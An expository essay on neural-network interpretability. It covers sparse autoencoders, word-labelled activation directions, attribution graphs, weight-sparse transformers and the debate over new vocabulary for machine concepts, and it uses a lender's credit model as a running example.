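At each word piece, a layer of the network holds a list of numbers, its activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum:

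activity ≈ constant + strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Each direction is a fixed list of numbers. Researchers call it a feature and hope it can serve as a covariate. The dictionary usually contains many more features than the layer has neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one word piece.

A layer with two neurons might have a dictionary of three features: debt (1, 0), illness (0, 1) and sport (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both debt and sport, so no simple name fits it. If the activity is (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder can describe it as sport at strength 1, or as debt and illness at strength 0.7 each. The penalty is lower for sport, because that description uses only one feature. Sport is a sensible guess if the network usually represents few things at a time, but it is wrong for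 a letter about debts caused by an illness.

The features come without labels. A researcher, or more often a language model, reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and suggests a label, such as "missed payments". To score the label, a second language model reads it along with some new passages and guesses how strong the feature is in each. The score measures how well the guesses match the real strengths. In a simpler version, the second model only picks out the passages in which the feature is active.

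Both tests resemble forward simulation, except that a language model takes the place of the person. A high score shows that the label is useful to a language model, but the label may contain terms that a loan officer doesn't know. The score also depends on which passages are used. A feature labelled "missed payments" may also respond, more weakly, to missed flights and missed penalties. A test that contrasts only the strongest passages with a few about cookery will miss these weaker responses. Ameisen and colleagues found that even ordinary neurons are easier to interpret when they are highly active, so labels based only on the strongest examples can look better than they are.

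Even an accurate label of this kind describes when a feature is active, not how the network uses it. Two features could both respond to missed payments, while one raises the predicted risk of default and the other only helps the network spell "payments".

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built from their features were worse at recognising harmful requests than a simple weighted sum of a layer's raw activity, and said they would put less work into sparse autoencoders. But the covariates in the weighted sum are the unnamed numbers that the features were supposed to replace, so a reader can understand little from it.

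### Directions that come with a word

A newer method avoids the separate labelling step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for directions in a language model's activity that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand passages so the result doesn't depend on one context. Each direction is labelled with the word it makes more likely, such as "orange".

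To test whether the labels describe real effects, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they swapped it for the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

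These directions are attractive covariates for a reader because they are named with ordinary words and only about 25 are typically active at once. Those 25 words may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since a model that has just read "shark" also activates "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the listed words were present at any point.

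But the directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features aligned with them, and the rest were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. In its basic form, the method also covers only concepts that the model can write as a single word piece.

To find out what the named part does, the researchers suppressed its most active directions. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero, but the model still judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So if a lender's model rated the tone of applicants' letters, a list of active words might contain nothing that affected the rating.

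### Tracing how the features combine

Features with good labels would give the auditor covariates, but she would still need to know how the network combines them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to make this readable too. Their method works in steps:

1. Train a replacement for the neurons, built from sparse features. For the two language models they studied, the number of features ranged from 300,000 to 30 million.
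2. Run the original model on one prompt. Hold fixed the pattern that determines which earlier words it draws information from, and add a correction wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output.

After step 2, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions. Another feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.7 contributes 1.4, just as two missed payments do in the loan formula. The lender's weight applies to every applicant, but the feature's weight applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at weights that apply across prompts and found them often harder to interpret.

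One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, in which the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing their first letters, and these features strengthen a feature for writing "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym. This account is easy to follow and matches how a person might describe the task.

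The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects which parts of the text the model takes information from. Their method holds that selection fixed and doesn't explain it. For the lender's model, such a graph might show that information about an illness reached the final prediction, but not why the information was taken from that sentence of the letter.

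The size of the graphs is also a problem. About a hundred features are active at each word piece, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features and draw a much simpler diagram. The diagram is readable partly because experts decided which features belong together.

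The replacement also doesn't always behave like the original. Without the corrections, the largest version for the smaller model predicted the same next word piece as the original in only 50% of test cases, though these were fairly hard cases in which the original was right but less than 80% confident. With the corrections, the results match exactly on the prompt being studied, but the replacement may reach them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph by changing individual features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations.

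### Training networks with few connections

Developers can train a network to be simple from the start instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models that write Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

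They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and connections, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model relied on them.

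The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then writes the matching closing mark.

This is far smaller than what the other methods give a reader:

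| Circuit | Nodes | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Built from sparse autoencoder features, in earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite | Thousands | Hundreds of thousands |
| Ameisen and colleagues' graph for one prompt, after pruning | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |
| Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks | 12 | 9 |

The comparison is unfair to the first two, which dealt with ordinary models and often with harder tasks, but it shows how much a reader gains when the network itself is sparse.

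Gao and colleagues also used what they had learned to predict a mistake. In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close only one bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had foreseen the failure without calculating any outputs, which is what de Regt and colleagues ask of scientists who find a theory intelligible.

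The readers were the experts who had built the models. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even in these models, some units take part in several tasks, and more complex tasks produce less tidy circuits. The researchers measured interpretability mainly by the number of connections, which they acknowledge doesn't fully capture what people mean by the word.

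*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of individual nonzero weights have their own explanations, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so an explanation that is right for quotation marks may be incomplete for brackets. Merry and colleagues' test of coverage would also require an explanation of how the weights work together.

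Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. A lender might one day use such a translation to study one important behaviour of a large model, but these two small examples are only early evidence that this could work.

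### Old words or new ones

All these methods end with somebody choosing a name, and the network's units may not match any human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need new words for some of the machine's concepts. For example, researchers named one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in unknown ways.

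A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. "Thing" is too vague, and a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse. On this view, a complete description of every circuit would be too detailed to help. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand it in a meaningful way.

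Some people reply that existing words are enough, because a long description can stand in for any new term. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that such descriptions may be possible, but think they would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for giving new words to researchers who will use them every day, but a weaker one for giving them to a loan applicant, who would meet the word once and, like the readers of Lage and colleagues' alien rules, lose time over it.

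Others expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to share more human concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues think systems with superhuman abilities will probably move further away, because people can't yet have concepts for things they don't know how to do. Chess offers some evidence for this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers that are responsible for its better play. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers lack those concepts, which may be there in a form that is harder to detect.

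Whether people can learn a machine's concepts is a separate matter. Hewitt and colleagues' own experiments mostly went in the other direction. They trained a language model to respond to new words for human preferences, such as a word that controls the length of its answers, without changing any of its existing weights. The best evidence about human learners comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, who looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. (Kim worked on both papers.)

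Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that represented concepts that were new to human players and could be taught. They tested four grandmasters, all winners of a world championship title, on chess positions before and after showing them AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions.

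The grandmasters were also close to ideal students, because Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already knows, and few people's knowledge of chess is as close to AlphaZero's as a world champion's. They also learned from examples, and a player can find the right move without being able to explain the idea behind it. A lender that has to give reasons for refusing a loan would need someone who could put the model's concepts into words.
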